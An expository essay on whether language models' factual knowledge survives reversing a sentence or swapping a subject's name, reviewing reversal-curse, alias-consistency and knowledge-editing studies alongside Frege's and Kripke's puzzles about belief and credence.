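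The objection applies to the results on Wikipedia facts. In the question about Bobby Paterson, the options are all bands, so a model that can go from Love and Money to its bassist can check each one. In a forward multiple-choice question, the band is in the question and the bassists are in the options. The band appears in both kinds of question, so forward lookup should produce similar scores on both.

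Testing the objection requires facts that a model has learned in only one order. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* provides such a test, using the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' original experiments. The researchers fine-tuned several models on sentences that put either the name or the description first, then asked open and multiple-choice questions in both directions. LLaMA3-8B got these results:

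| Order in training | Description given, open question | Description given, multiple choice | Name given, open question | Name given, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 2.7% | 78.3% | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Description first | 86.1% | 31.4% | 4.9% | 28.1% |

The open-question figures measure how many of the right answer's words appear in the model's response, so they are not strictly comparable with multiple-choice accuracy, where guessing would score 25%.

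The result for facts taught name first resembles the one on Wikipedia facts. The model almost never produced the name from the description, but usually picked it out of four names. Forward lookup explains this well, since the model had learned to go from each name to its description.

For facts taught description first, recall was much better than recognition. The model usually produced the name when it saw only the description, but when the researchers added four names to choose from, one of them correct, the model did little better than guessing. Recognition should have been easier if the model had represented the fact in both directions, or if it could look facts up from whichever item came first in training, because the question included the description. The model seems to have started from the names, even when it had learned to start from the description.

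*Delving into the Reversal Curse* calls this a "thinking bias" and supports it with another experiment. The researchers asked four models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. When a question gave a description and asked for a name, the models began the fact with a name at least 70% of the time, even for facts they had learned with the description first. One model had learned that the composer of an underwater symphony is called Uriah Hawthorne, but it wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, and chose Pendleton.

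When LLaMA2-7B wrote down a fact before answering questions about name-first facts, its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 97.3% on questions that gave a name and asked for a description, but fell from 64.8% to 56.5% on those that gave a description and asked for a name. The model could recall the description from the one name in the first kind of question, but the second kind had four names in the options, and it probably had to choose one before it had compared them.

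The bias may come from ordinary text. In a sample from Wikipedia, 76.9% of the complete sentences containing a person's name had that name as their subject. The bias was hard to remove. Multiple-choice accuracy on the description-first facts stayed near chance both with 20 passes through the training data instead of three and with practice questions about other people. The much larger LLaMA3-70B showed the same pattern, scoring 95.8% on open questions and 26.7% in multiple choice.

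*Delving into the Reversal Curse* takes the success with name-first facts as a counterexample to the claim that models cannot understand that A and B are equivalent. That seems too strong, because a model that understood the equivalence should also have recognised the description-first facts. The success does show that the model can use a stored association to judge a name it is given, not just repeat its training sentences, which counts against a strict string-bound reading. But the association still runs in one direction, which fits the cue-bound reading.

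These experiments were small and used artificial facts, and GPT-5 may recognise answers in a different way. The Wikipedia results cannot show whether it does, because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which orders each fact appeared in its training data. Calderon and colleagues call a question forward or reverse according to one Wikipedia passage, but another page may introduce Paterson first and then mention his band. Such text may explain why GPT-5 answered 74% of the reverse questions without options, whereas models trained on invented facts in one order answer almost none. It may also explain some of GPT-5's success in multiple choice.

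### Thinking as a source of options

Thinking could similarly help with reverse questions, by letting a model write its own options. A model that has to name the band Paterson formed could list Scottish bands of the 1980s and recall the bassist of each. It would need only the forward association and a good guess about which bands to list. GPT-4 did something like this when it used the verse number to find a preceding Bible verse.

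Gekhman and colleagues found that models often list candidate answers while thinking. Their experiment with related facts does not rule out this explanation. They deleted statements that connected the answer with the question, but the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list of facts, and the model might have used it as an option.

The finding that thinking recovers mostly encoded facts also doesn't show whether thinking gives the model direct access to a reverse association or lets it check candidates with a forward one. Checking a candidate requires knowing the forward fact, which the encoding questions test, so Calderon and colleagues would expect the same pattern either way.

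The filler experiment is harder to explain this way, because "Let me think" contains no candidate answers. The model may have generated some internally, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Gekhman and colleagues also did not separate reverse questions from forward ones, so it is unclear whether filler helps with the reverse ones.

Even if thinking works by trying out candidates, it lets the model use a fact in its weights to answer a question it would otherwise have got wrong. This supports the limited-retrieval reading for the forward fact, but not the stronger claim that the model has a two-way association that it fails to retrieve.

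### A first letter instead of an option

A better test would help the model without giving it the answer. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with words and their definitions. Dictionaries put the word first, so asking for a word from its definition is rather like asking a reverse question. They gave six models 1,503 English definitions and 903 Chinese ones, and counted a failure only if a model missed the word in all 21 attempts.

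Each model failed on between 15% and 29% of the English words. The models could recognise most of these in multiple choice, but some of that was guesswork. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong word that was close to the definition, the models chose the wrong word in roughly 30–40% of the English cases. They chose the right word much more often when it was available, so they were not relying only on a rough match with the definition.

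The researchers then told the models the first letter of the word. On English words that the models had failed to produce, the success rate rose to 61.6%, compared with 11.2% when they tried again without the letter. A wrong first letter reduced the rate to 4.8%. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, had to name the belief that countries should manage their foreign relations alone. It answered "isolationism" 21 times. When told that the word began with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts.

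The model's string probabilities can explain this result without any further hidden state. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer, "isolationism", a probability of 0.97, the right answer, "unilateralism", 0.01, and all other words beginning with "u" 0.001 together. "Unilateralism" then ranks above nearly every other word, but there is about an 82% chance that it won't appear in 20 attempts. Once the first letter rules out "isolationism", the probability of "unilateralism" rises to 0.01/0.011, or about 91%.

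For the invented celebrities, however, Berglund and colleagues found that the right name was no more probable than a random one, so removing the leading answer would bring up the right one only by chance. When a model answers wrongly, the right answer may therefore be a strong runner-up or no more probable than a random answer. Premise 3, that the probability of the reversed sentence often does not rise, is true only in the second case.

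Xia and colleagues could not rule out that the model searches for words with the right first letter and checks each against the definition, which would again be forward lookup. Their results also may not carry over to facts about people and places, since a similar cue recovered only 2.0% of the failures on 300 questions that were not about words. A model was about as likely to say that a missed word was on the tip of its tongue when it could not recognise the word as when it could.

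### When recognition comes first

Models may also go through a stage of learning in which they recognise a fact but cannot yet recall it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on 150 invented facts, each worded in ten ways. One fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. After every pass through the data, the researchers tested whether the models could produce the right answer, confirm it and reject a wrong one. They averaged the scores for confirming and rejecting, so a model that always answered yes would get 50%.

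All eight models learned to verify facts before they could produce them. At some points, verification accuracy was well above chance while production accuracy was close to zero. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts, but lost the ability to verify them more slowly.

This suggests that models may also recognise facts they cannot recall because those facts are weakly stored, rather than well stored but hard to reach. To verify an answer, a model has to choose between yes and no, and giving the right choice a slightly higher probability may be enough. To produce the answer, it has to make the right words more probable than anything else it might write. This explanation is less likely for the facts in Calderon and colleagues' study, since the models could usually reproduce those facts in context.

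Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in newer models. They asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it was right 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve how often it produced the right score. The large gains from thinking on Wikipedia facts were measured against no thinking at all, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Basketball scores are also hard to work out from related facts, because little else about a game suggests exactly how many points each team scored.

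### Affirming the old answer and the new one

In the same study, Davidson and colleagues then took models that had learned the original answer and trained them on sentences that gave a new one. The models soon produced only the new answer, but when asked about each answer separately, they often confirmed both.

This is a problem for anyone who treats recognition as a sign of belief. If two propositions $p$ and $q$ cannot both be true, probability theory requires

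$$cr(p) + cr(q) \le 1$$

Hofweber and colleagues would calculate each credence from the model's probabilities of answering yes and no. If the probability of yes is close to 1 for both, the two credences add up to nearly 2. Either the model's credences are badly incoherent, or its probability of answering yes does not measure credence.

In some cases, a model can affirm both an old answer and a new one without being incoherent. A disease can have two cures, so a model trained on a second one need not reject the first, and nothing in the training sentences stated that the old answer was wrong. The model would be incoherent only if it affirmed two answers to a question that allows just one.

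Song charts provide such questions, because only one song can hold a given rank in a given week. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a particular rank on the Billboard Hot 100 in a particular week. The models were worse at rejecting songs that had held that rank the week before or after than at rejecting other songs from the top ten. The effect faded as the weeks got further apart. The models had some tendency to affirm an answer because it was right at a nearby date.

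Perhaps a model answers yes when it has learned a connection between the items in the question, even if that connection no longer holds. That would explain why models still confirm an old fact after an update. It would also make recognition a better test of what a model has stored than of what it believes. Someone who learns that a country has moved its capital will remember the old one, and may even recognise it faster than the new one, but will not say that it is still the capital.

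A production test, by contrast, elicits only one answer at a time, so a model that produces the new answer may have rejected the old one or may only rank it second. Asking the model which of the two answers is correct now would test this more directly, since it would have to choose between two answers it recognises.

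## Facts known under one name and not another

Jack Back and David Guetta are the same person, so a question about a fact has the same answer and runs in the same direction under either name. If a model gets only one of the two questions right, the direction of the fact can't be the reason. Nishida and colleagues built the RedirectQA dataset to measure how often this happens. It keeps the fact and the answer fixed and changes only the subject's name.

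### One fact, several names

Wikipedia redirects readers who look up "NYT" to its article on *The New York Times*. Its editors label many of these redirects by type, such as initialisms, birth names and misspellings. Nishida and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and used the redirects to find other names for the subjects, treating each article's title as the standard name. Some redirects lead from one thing to another, such as from a book to its author, so the researchers kept only 33 types that contain real variants of a name. This gave them 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair ask for the same fact, one using the standard name and the other an alternative.

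The tests covered 13 models, from the small Pythia-410M to GPT-4o-mini. Spelling variants, such as "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy, had the least effect on whether the answer was right. Alternative names, such as "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder, and abbreviations had the most effect. Common mistakes, such as "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo, fell in between. Initialisms were especially hard. Longer versions of a name caused less trouble, perhaps because they keep some of the words in the familiar one. Larger models were usually more consistent than smaller ones from the same family, but none of the 13 was fully consistent. A second wording of the questions gave much the same pattern.

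"J M Coetzee" and "J. M. Coetzee" are different sequences of tokens, so a model that had tied its facts to exact strings would have trouble with both spellings and aliases. Spelling has only a small effect, which suggests that the facts aren't tied to exact strings, and that aliases don't flip answers merely because any change to a prompt can.

Names can also contain clues to the answer. Pythia-12B answered that José García Castro plays baseball, but correctly answered that Pepillo II, another name for him, plays soccer. The model may have learned the fact under the nickname, or it may have guessed, since "Pepillo II" looks like the nickname of a Spanish footballer. Similarly, someone who has never heard of *The New York Times* can guess which country it comes from by its full name, but not from "NYT".

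### What 23.7% disagreement means

Before building RedirectQA, Nishida and colleagues ran a preliminary test of Pythia-12B. They used PopQA, an existing set of questions about more and less popular subjects, and added alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects. This gave 14,489 pairs:

| | Right under the standard name | Wrong under the standard name |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the alternative name | 4,285 | 608 |
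| Wrong under the alternative name | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The model was right under only one of the two names in 3,429 pairs, or 23.7%. To interpret this number, it helps to know how many flips to expect if success under one name had nothing to do with success under the other. Pythia was right 49.0% of the time under standard names and 33.8% of the time under alternative ones. If the two were independent, the share of flips would be

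$$0.490 \times 0.662 + 0.510 \times 0.338 \approx 0.497$$

or about 50%. On the other hand, the model was less accurate under alternative names, so at least 15.3% of the pairs had to flip. The actual figure is much closer to this minimum than to 50%. When Pythia was right under the standard name, it was also right under the alternative 60% of the time. When it was wrong under the standard name, it was right under the alternative only 8% of the time.

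Popularity alone could produce a similar result, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that the two names lead to the same stored fact. Suppose the model has learned each fact twice, once under each name, and half the questions are about famous people and half about obscure people. Under either name, it answers 90% of the questions about famous people correctly and 10% of those about obscure people. Within each half, success under one name is independent of success under the other, so the share of flips is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. But the model's overall accuracy is 50% under each name, so the calculation above would predict 50% flips. The answers under the two names agree more often than predicted only because some people are famous and others aren't.

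Guessable answers have the same effect. If a model answers "politician" for every unfamiliar name, it will be right under both names for politicians and wrong under both for everyone else, so it will never flip despite having learned nothing about any of them. The pairs in the table also overlap, since they come from only 4,292 facts and a subject with many nicknames contributes many pairs.

### How often each name appears in training

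Nishida and colleagues examined the training text of three model families, including Pythia, to see whether models share knowledge across different names for the same subject. They used a program that links names in a text to Wikipedia articles to count how often each question's subject appeared under any name and how often it appeared under the name in the question. If a model stored facts separately for each name, mentions under other names should not help it answer the question.

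The two counts tend to rise together, so the researchers used partial correlations, which measure how strongly two quantities are related once a third has been held constant. For total mentions $E$, accuracy $A$ and mentions under the name in the question $S$, the partial correlation is

$$\rho_{EA \mid S} = \frac{\rho_{EA} - \rho_{ES}\,\rho_{SA}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ES}^2)(1-\rho_{SA}^2)}}$$

with both counts on a logarithmic scale. For Pythia-12B and standard names, accuracy had a correlation of 0.244 with total mentions and 0.197 with mentions under that name. The partial correlations were 0.148 and −0.009. These figures imply that the two counts had a correlation of about 0.83 with each other. Since 0.83 × 0.244 is about 0.20, total mentions account for the whole of the 0.197. Once they are known, the frequency of the standard name itself predicts nothing more.

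For alternative names, total mentions and mentions of the name itself both helped to predict Pythia-12B's accuracy, with partial correlations of 0.146 and 0.064. In the largest OLMo 2 model, which has 32 billion parameters, mentions of the name itself had the stronger correlation, at 0.114 against 0.065 for total mentions. So it isn't clear that larger models depend less on particular names.

These results are evidence against separate storage for each name, but the effects are small. A partial correlation of 0.148 corresponds to about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. The Pythia analysis also covered only 14% of the combinations of fact and name, because the researchers had to leave out names that their program never found in the text. This excluded many rare aliases, which would have been the hardest test. Shared words may also explain part of the result. An article that introduces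 David Guetta will often call him "Guetta" afterwards, and a model could apply what it learns there to "David Guetta" because both names contain the surname.

### Does the model know that the names corefer?

A model may get Jack Back's occupation wrong because it doesn't know that he is Guetta. Nishida and colleagues therefore asked Pythia-12B questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" For every true pair of names, they made two false ones, one by changing a random character and one by substituting the name of a similar person or thing.

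Pythia answered yes to 33.4% of the true pairs and 28.9% of the false ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true pairs and on false pairs, was 0.522, where guessing would give 0.5. The low score may partly reflect the format, since Pythia has no special training in answering questions.

Pythia's accuracy on these questions also doesn't explain which names cause trouble. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.507 for spelling variants, even though its factual answers agreed most often for those names. It did about equally well on initialisms and long names, although initialisms caused many more flips. Pythia can apparently give the same factual answers under two spellings without being able to confirm that they belong to the same person.

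A fact learned under one name seems to be partly available under others. Changing the spelling does less damage than we would expect if each name had its own set of facts, and mentions under other names help. But accuracy falls from 49% to 34% when the name changes, which should not happen if every name gave equal access to one set of facts. The fall could mean that some names fail to retrieve the stored fact (the limited-retrieval reading) or that each fact is tied to a group of similar names (the cue-bound reading). To decide between them, researchers need to control which name a model learns a fact under.

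### Changing a fact under one name

Researchers can edit a fact in a model under one name and check whether the answer also changes under another. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested several editing methods this way in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For example, if they edited a model to give the musician Prince a new sibling, it should also name that sibling when asked about Prince Roger Nelson.

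When Cohen and colleagues edited a fact under one name, the new answer carried over to the alias at least 86.8% of the time for every model, method and set of facts. The same edits did much worse on other consequences, such as the profession of Prince's sibling. But they counted only edits that had worked and test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, which probably favoured aliases that already led to the right fact.

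Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, found lower scores on 120 edits from the same benchmark, using facts about popular subjects:

| Method | GPT2-XL, original name | GPT2-XL, alias | LLaMA2-7B, original name | LLaMA2-7B, alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96% | 53% | 99% | 73% |
| MEMIT | 55% | 22% | 98% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 30% | 25% | 48% | 24% |
| New fact in the prompt (IKE) | 96% | 1% | 93% | 5% |

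Some of the low alias scores reflect edits that also failed under the original name. MEMIT, for example, scored 22% with the alias but only 55% with the original name. IKE's scores are harder to explain, because IKE puts the new fact in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues did the same, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", and GPT-3 then answered every alias question correctly.

ROME's results suggest how a fact can carry over from one name to another. ROME stores the new fact under a key computed from the subject's name, so the edit affects another name only if that name's key is similar. Cao and colleagues used ROME to change only layer 5 of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers. If the edit works under an alias, the model has probably computed similar keys for both names by layer 5. The edit could also work under an alias because it made the new answer likelier after every name, but on another dataset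 ROME left 91% of LLaMA2-7B's answers to unrelated questions intact.

This is better evidence of sharing than the correlations, because the researchers changed the fact under one name and saw the effect under another. An edit with ROME usually carries over to an alias, whereas editing hardly improves left-to-right models' answers to reverse questions. Premise 3, that the probability of an equivalent sentence often does not rise, is therefore much weaker for familiar aliases than for reversals.

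In *UNIEDIT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested model-editing methods on aliases alone and on aliases combined with other changes, such as reversing the relation or adding a step of reasoning. Most methods did worse on the combinations.

### Brand names and generic names

Drugs are a practical example, since sertraline and Zoloft are the same medicine. Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, swapped brand and generic names in medical exam questions and found that models did worse. The models may have failed to connect the names, but they may also have seen the questions in training, in which case replacing a distinctive word would make the questions less familiar.

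Drug names can also contain clues, because many generic names have an ending that indicates the type of drug. Propranolol, for example, has the ending "-olol", which indicates a beta blocker, but its brand name, Inderal, has no such ending. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examines shortcuts based on the form of drug names, and *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that models rely too much on names when identifying the ingredients of Chinese drugs. A model could therefore answer correctly under one name but not the other without having stored the fact.

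The choice of name also depends on the audience. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted the names models used when recommending psychiatric drugs. Among answers that mentioned sertraline under either name, "Zoloft" appeared in 16.5% of those to clinicians, 29.2% of those to caregivers and 35.3% of those to patients. About 23% of these answers overall used both names, so the models had presumably learned to associate the two names.

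Premise 1 has to allow for how common each wording is, because the probability of "Zoloft" can double when a patient asks instead of a clinician, without any change in what the model knows about the drug. A fair test varies the name in the question and measures the probability of the same answer each time, as RedirectQA does.

### Pronouns and indirect questions

Much of what people write about someone doesn't name them. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, labelled references to people and things in Wikipedia, including ones like "he" and "the team", and then trained 12 models on it. This let them check whether a model learned facts better from text that used explicit names.

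For facts whose subject and answer appeared together in more than 1,000 passages, the training text used explicit names more often for questions the model later got right than for those it got wrong. The difference was smaller for facts with 10 to 1,000 passages. There was no difference for the rarest facts, for which the training text always used explicit names.

This difference suggests that "he" is less useful to a model than a name. A model can learn about Guetta from "he is a DJ" only if it links "he" to Guetta while processing the sentence. But passages that use names may also state facts more clearly, which could account for some of the difference. Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing pronouns with names in the training text to see whether this improves learning.

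Indirect questions cause a similar problem after training. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, compared direct questions about 1,742 facts with questions set in a short story. For example, a direct question asked for a country's official language, while the indirect version described someone travelling there on business and asked which official language that person should use on local forms. The travellers had invented names that did not occur in several large collections of text.

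Accuracy fell in all five languages tested, though questions about continents were hardly affected and a few others became easier. Larger models usually lost less accuracy. The prompt still included the country's ordinary name, so an unfamiliar name can't explain the fall. Some of the errors with aliases may likewise come from the extra work of identifying the subject, even when the model knows both names.

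### Teaching the identity separately

The best test would use invented people, so that researchers control everything the model learns about them. They could teach a model that Daphne Barrington was born in Oslo and, in separate documents, that Daphne Barrington writes novels as Mira Holt. No training document would mention both Mira Holt and Oslo. The researchers would then ask the model where Mira Holt was born.

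For comparison, they would train a second copy of the model on the same documents, except that Daphne Barrington's pen name would be Ines Vale and Mira Holt would belong to someone else. If $q$ is the question about Mira Holt, the effect of the identity is

$$\log P_{\text{Daphne is Mira}}(\text{Oslo} \mid q) - \log P_{\text{Daphne is Ines}}(\text{Oslo} \mid q)$$

Both models would have seen "Oslo" and "Mira Holt" equally often, so a positive difference would mean that the model had used the identity.

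The researchers would also have to state the identity in both orders. Because of the reversal curse, a model that had only read "Daphne Barrington writes as Mira Holt" might fail to identify Mira Holt as Daphne Barrington. They would need to test recall of the identity and the birthplace separately. If the model recalls each 90% of the time, and the two are independent, it can combine them only 81% of the time.

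In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind with seven invented chatbots. They trained models on descriptions such as "The Pangolin AI replies in German", and on separate documents saying that a company called Latent had released Pangolin. They then asked the models to respond as Latent's AI assistant, using prompts that mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, and did not let them reason step by step.

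The best model, LLaMA-13B, did the right task 9% of the time, compared with about 2% for an untrained baseline. This is an average over seven tasks, so a model that did one of them 63% of the time and never did the others would also score 9%. When given one of the prompts, GPT-3 models answered most test questions in German. No document about Latent mentioned German, so Berglund and colleagues conclude that the models had combined the two facts.

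The low average doesn't show that the models usually failed to connect the names, because they also had to act on the description, which was harder for them than recalling it. Even when the prompt named the chatbot, GPT-3 did the right task only 17% of the time after training on varied descriptions without examples, and no more than 6% after training on a single repeated description. In addition, "Latent's AI assistant" is a description, not a second name, and it identifies Pangolin only if Latent has no other assistant.

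Later results are more encouraging. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained models on separate pieces of information that identified something only when combined. The models worked out what it was and used this in new tasks. One could try the same with names by training a model on the distances between a city with a made-up name and several real cities, then asking which country the city is in. If the model worked out that the city was Paris, it could use what it had already learned about Paris.

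A model that passes such a test may still store the fact under only one name. It could first recall that Mira Holt is Daphne Barrington, then recall that Daphne was born in Oslo. Researchers could test for this by changing Daphne's birthplace in the model and checking whether the answer for Mira changes too, then changing the birthplace under Mira's name and asking about Daphne. A model that looks up Mira's birthplace through Daphne should give the new answer for Mira after the first change, but might not give the new answer for Daphne after the second.

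## Whether two names give two propositions

According to premise 2 of the argument, replacing a name with a coreferring one leaves the proposition unchanged. But people can know a fact about someone under one name and not under another, and philosophers disagree about what such people believe.

### Cicero and Tully

English writers used to call the Roman orator Cicero "Tully". A student who doesn't know this may accept "Cicero was an orator" and doubt "Tully was an orator". The student isn't being irrational, because nothing in the sentences shows that both names belong to one man. Yet if the sentences express the same proposition, the student seems to believe and doubt the same thing. This is Frege's puzzle, which the German logician Gottlob Frege raised in 1892. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* surveys the main answers.

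Frege's answer is that a name has both a reference and a sense, which is the way it presents the thing it refers to. "Hesperus" presents Venus as a star seen in the evening, and "Phosphorus" presents it as one seen in the morning. "Cicero" and "Tully" also have different senses, so the two sentences express different propositions, and the student believes only one of them.

Russellians, such as the philosopher Nathan Salmon, think that a name contributes only its bearer to the proposition. "Cicero was an orator" and "Tully was an orator" then express the same proposition, which the student believes under one guise, or way of thinking of Cicero, and not under another. This has the odd result that "The student believes that Tully was an orator" is true. Many Russellians reply that it is true but misleading, like saying "John is sober today" about a man who never drinks. Critics object that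 such reports lead us to expect the wrong behaviour. If we are told that Lois Lane believes that Clark Kent is strong, we expect her to ask him to move the heavy boxes in her office, but she doesn't. The Russellian has to explain her behaviour by the guise under which she believes the proposition.

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds where it is true. Cicero and Tully are the same man in every possible world, so both sentences pick out the same set. Stalnaker explains the student's ignorance by appealing to propositions about words, as Chalmers notes in *Probability and Propositions*. The student does not know that "Tully" names the man whom "Cicero" names, a proposition that is true in some worlds and false in others. A drawback of the theory is that it recognises only one necessary truth, so a child who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 would believe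 every theorem of mathematics.

Sententialists, including Rudolf Carnap and W. V. Quine, say that belief relates a person to a sentence. On this view there is no puzzle, because the student accepts one sentence and not the other. But a Czech who knows no English can believe that Superman can fly without having any attitude to the English sentence "Superman can fly". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* adds the opposite case. Someone who doesn't know what "fly" means may believe that this sentence is true because a reliable person said so, yet not believe that Superman can fly. On the string-bound reading, a language model is in a similar position, because it has learned only which sentences are likely.

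Carnap tried to solve the translation problem by saying that the believer must accept some sentence suitably related to the one in the report. He then had to explain this relation without saying that the two sentences express the same proposition, because that would bring back the theory he meant to replace.

### Pierre and Paderewski

Frege's answer seems most plausible when two names come with different descriptions, as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" do. Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, points out that most people who have heard of both Cicero and Tully could say no more about either than "a famous Roman orator". They can still wonder whether Cicero and Tully were one man or two, and even suspect that Cicero was bald and Tully was not. They associate the same description with both names, so a difference in descriptions can't explain this.

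Kripke also thinks philosophers have been too quick to blame the puzzle on swapping names. He derives the same puzzle from two principles that people use all the time. Under the disquotation principle, a normal English speaker who sincerely assents, on reflection, to "London is pretty" believes that London is pretty. Under the translation principle, a translation of a true sentence is also true.

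Pierre, who speaks only French, hears good things about London and concludes "Londres est jolie". By the two principles, he believes that London is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating. He comes to assent to "London is not pretty", so he also believes that London is not pretty. He does not realise that "Londres" and "London" name the same city, and he has not changed his mind about Londres. Even if he is a leading logician, he cannot find the mistake by logic alone, because he "lacks information, not logical acumen", as Kripke puts it.

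A second case uses only one name. Peter learns that Paderewski was a famous pianist, and later hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. They were the same man, but Peter doubts that politicians are musical and assumes that they are two people. He therefore accepts "Paderewski had musical talent" when thinking of the pianist and rejects it when thinking of the politician. This is awkward for a simple sententialist, because Peter both accepts and rejects the same sentence.

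Kripke leaves the puzzle unsolved. He concludes that such cases strain our normal practice of ascribing beliefs, perhaps to the point of breakdown, and that it would be foolish to infer from them whether names are interchangeable. Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, takes the puzzle to refute a simple analysis of belief sentences. He thinks the analysis also fails because it requires believers to know the essences of things.

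These cases matter for methods that measure a model's beliefs by its assent. Hofweber and colleagues' Minimal Assent Connection, which calculates a credence from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", is in effect a disquotation principle that allows degrees of belief. It would give Pierre a credence near 1 that London is pretty when he is asked in French, and near 0 when he is asked in English. Nobody would conclude that Pierre has no beliefs about London. When a model gives different answers under two names, the method may have failed in the same way.

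### Credence under two names

In *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence*, Chalmers extends the puzzle to degrees of belief. He argues against referentialism, the view that the objects and properties a credence is about determine what it is a credence in. Russellians usually hold this view, and so do possible-worlds theorists who treat names as described above.

His earlier paper, "Probability and Propositions", gives an example based on *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*. Utterson knows that Dr Jekyll has a property P, and that 10% of people with P have schizophrenia. Among people who have both P and another property, Q, the figure is 90%. His credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia is therefore 0.1, and it would be 0.9 on the supposition that Jekyll has Q. He then sees that Mr Hyde has Q. He has no reason to think that Jekyll is Hyde, so it would be a mistake to raise his credence that Jekyll has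 schizophrenia. But Jekyll is Hyde, so according to referentialism Utterson has learned that Jekyll has Q and should raise his credence to 0.9.

Another example shows that evidence can support an identity. In the 1980s, someone calling herself Wanda Tinasky wrote a series of comic letters to newspapers in northern California. Many people suspected the novelist Thomas Pynchon, but the author is now widely believed to be a little-known poet, Tom Hawkins. Suppose a scholar starts out undecided between the two, and then finds similarities in style that had a probability of 0.99 if Hawkins wrote the letters and 0.01 if Pynchon did. If $H$ is the hypothesis that Tinasky is Hawkins and $E$ is the evidence, Bayes' theorem gives

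$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.5}{0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.5} = 0.99$$

This is ordinary good reasoning. But if Tinasky is Hawkins, referentialism equates $H$ with the proposition that Tinasky is Tinasky. The scholar was certain of that from the start, so on this view the evidence could not have raised the scholar's credence in $H$ from 0.5 to 0.99.

A Russellian can say that the scholar's credence is 1 under one guise and 0.5 under another. Chalmers objects that this requires a separate set of probabilities for each guise, and that standard probability theory has no rule for how information under one guise should affect credences under another. Assigning credences to guise-proposition pairs would work better, but then the things that have credences differ whenever the guises do, which is close to Frege's view.

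Assigning credences to sentences has other problems. Chalmers imagines Fred, who stands in a room full of mirrors with three red balls and seems to see hundreds. He looks at one in a mirror on his left and another in a mirror on his right, and has a credence of about one-third that they are the same ball. He has no names for the balls, so his uncertainty is not about words. This also counts against explaining every case of mistaken identity by ignorance of words. The objection has less force for a model trained only on text, which can encounter Cicero only through words.

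Chalmers proposes that credences attach to sets of epistemically possible scenarios, which are roughly the ways the world could be that reasoning alone can't rule out. Tinasky is Hawkins in some of these scenarios and not in others, so someone can have a credence of 0.5 that they are the same person.

Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, also argues that a person's credence about something depends on how they pick it out. Someone who doesn't know that George Orwell was Eric Blair's pen name can have a high credence that Orwell is a writer and a low credence that Blair is. Mahtani thinks attempts to adapt the Russellian view to credence either accept this dependence or face serious problems. She also finds difficulties with every account she considers of what credences attach to, including Chalmers's.

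So a person can rationally have different credences in two sentences that differ only in coreferring names. If a model gives the sentences different probabilities, that alone does not rule out that the probabilities are credences.

### Reversals and names compared

Reversing a sentence is different because it introduces no new name. "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" and "The first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova" contain the same name and description. So on Frege's account the senses are the same, and on the Russellian account there is no new guise. A person who understands both sentences could learn nothing that would justify accepting one and doubting the other.

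Some theories might still count them as different propositions. Many philosophers think propositions have a structure that partly mirrors that of sentences. Salmon, for example, distinguishes the proposition that Superman is stronger than Superman from the proposition that Superman is stronger than himself. A philosopher who makes such distinctions could also say that "Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother" and "Cruise is Pfeiffer's son" express different propositions, since one contains the relation of being a mother and the other the relation of being a son.

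This would make premise 2 false for some reversals, but it would hardly weaken the argument. Probability theory requires equal credences in logically equivalent propositions, so premise 1 could refer to equivalent propositions instead of identical ones. Anyone who understands "mother" and "son" can see that, given that Cruise is male, the two sentences are either both true or both false. The models also probably did not fail because they didn't understand the words. The models that Zhu and colleagues trained had learned how "father" and "son" are related, but they still did much worse when the names changed places.

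The same repair does not work for names. In every possible world where Cicero was an orator, so was Tully, but this cannot be deduced by logic alone. As Chalmers points out, the axioms of probability require certainty about logical truths, but not about all necessary truths.

| Account | Reversed sentence | Sentence with a coreferring name | Problem for the argument from names |
|---|---|---|---|
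| Frege | Same proposition, or an obviously equivalent one | Different proposition | Premise 2 is false |
| Russellians | Same proposition, or an obviously equivalent one | Same proposition, under another guise | Premise 1 is false, because credence can vary with the guise |
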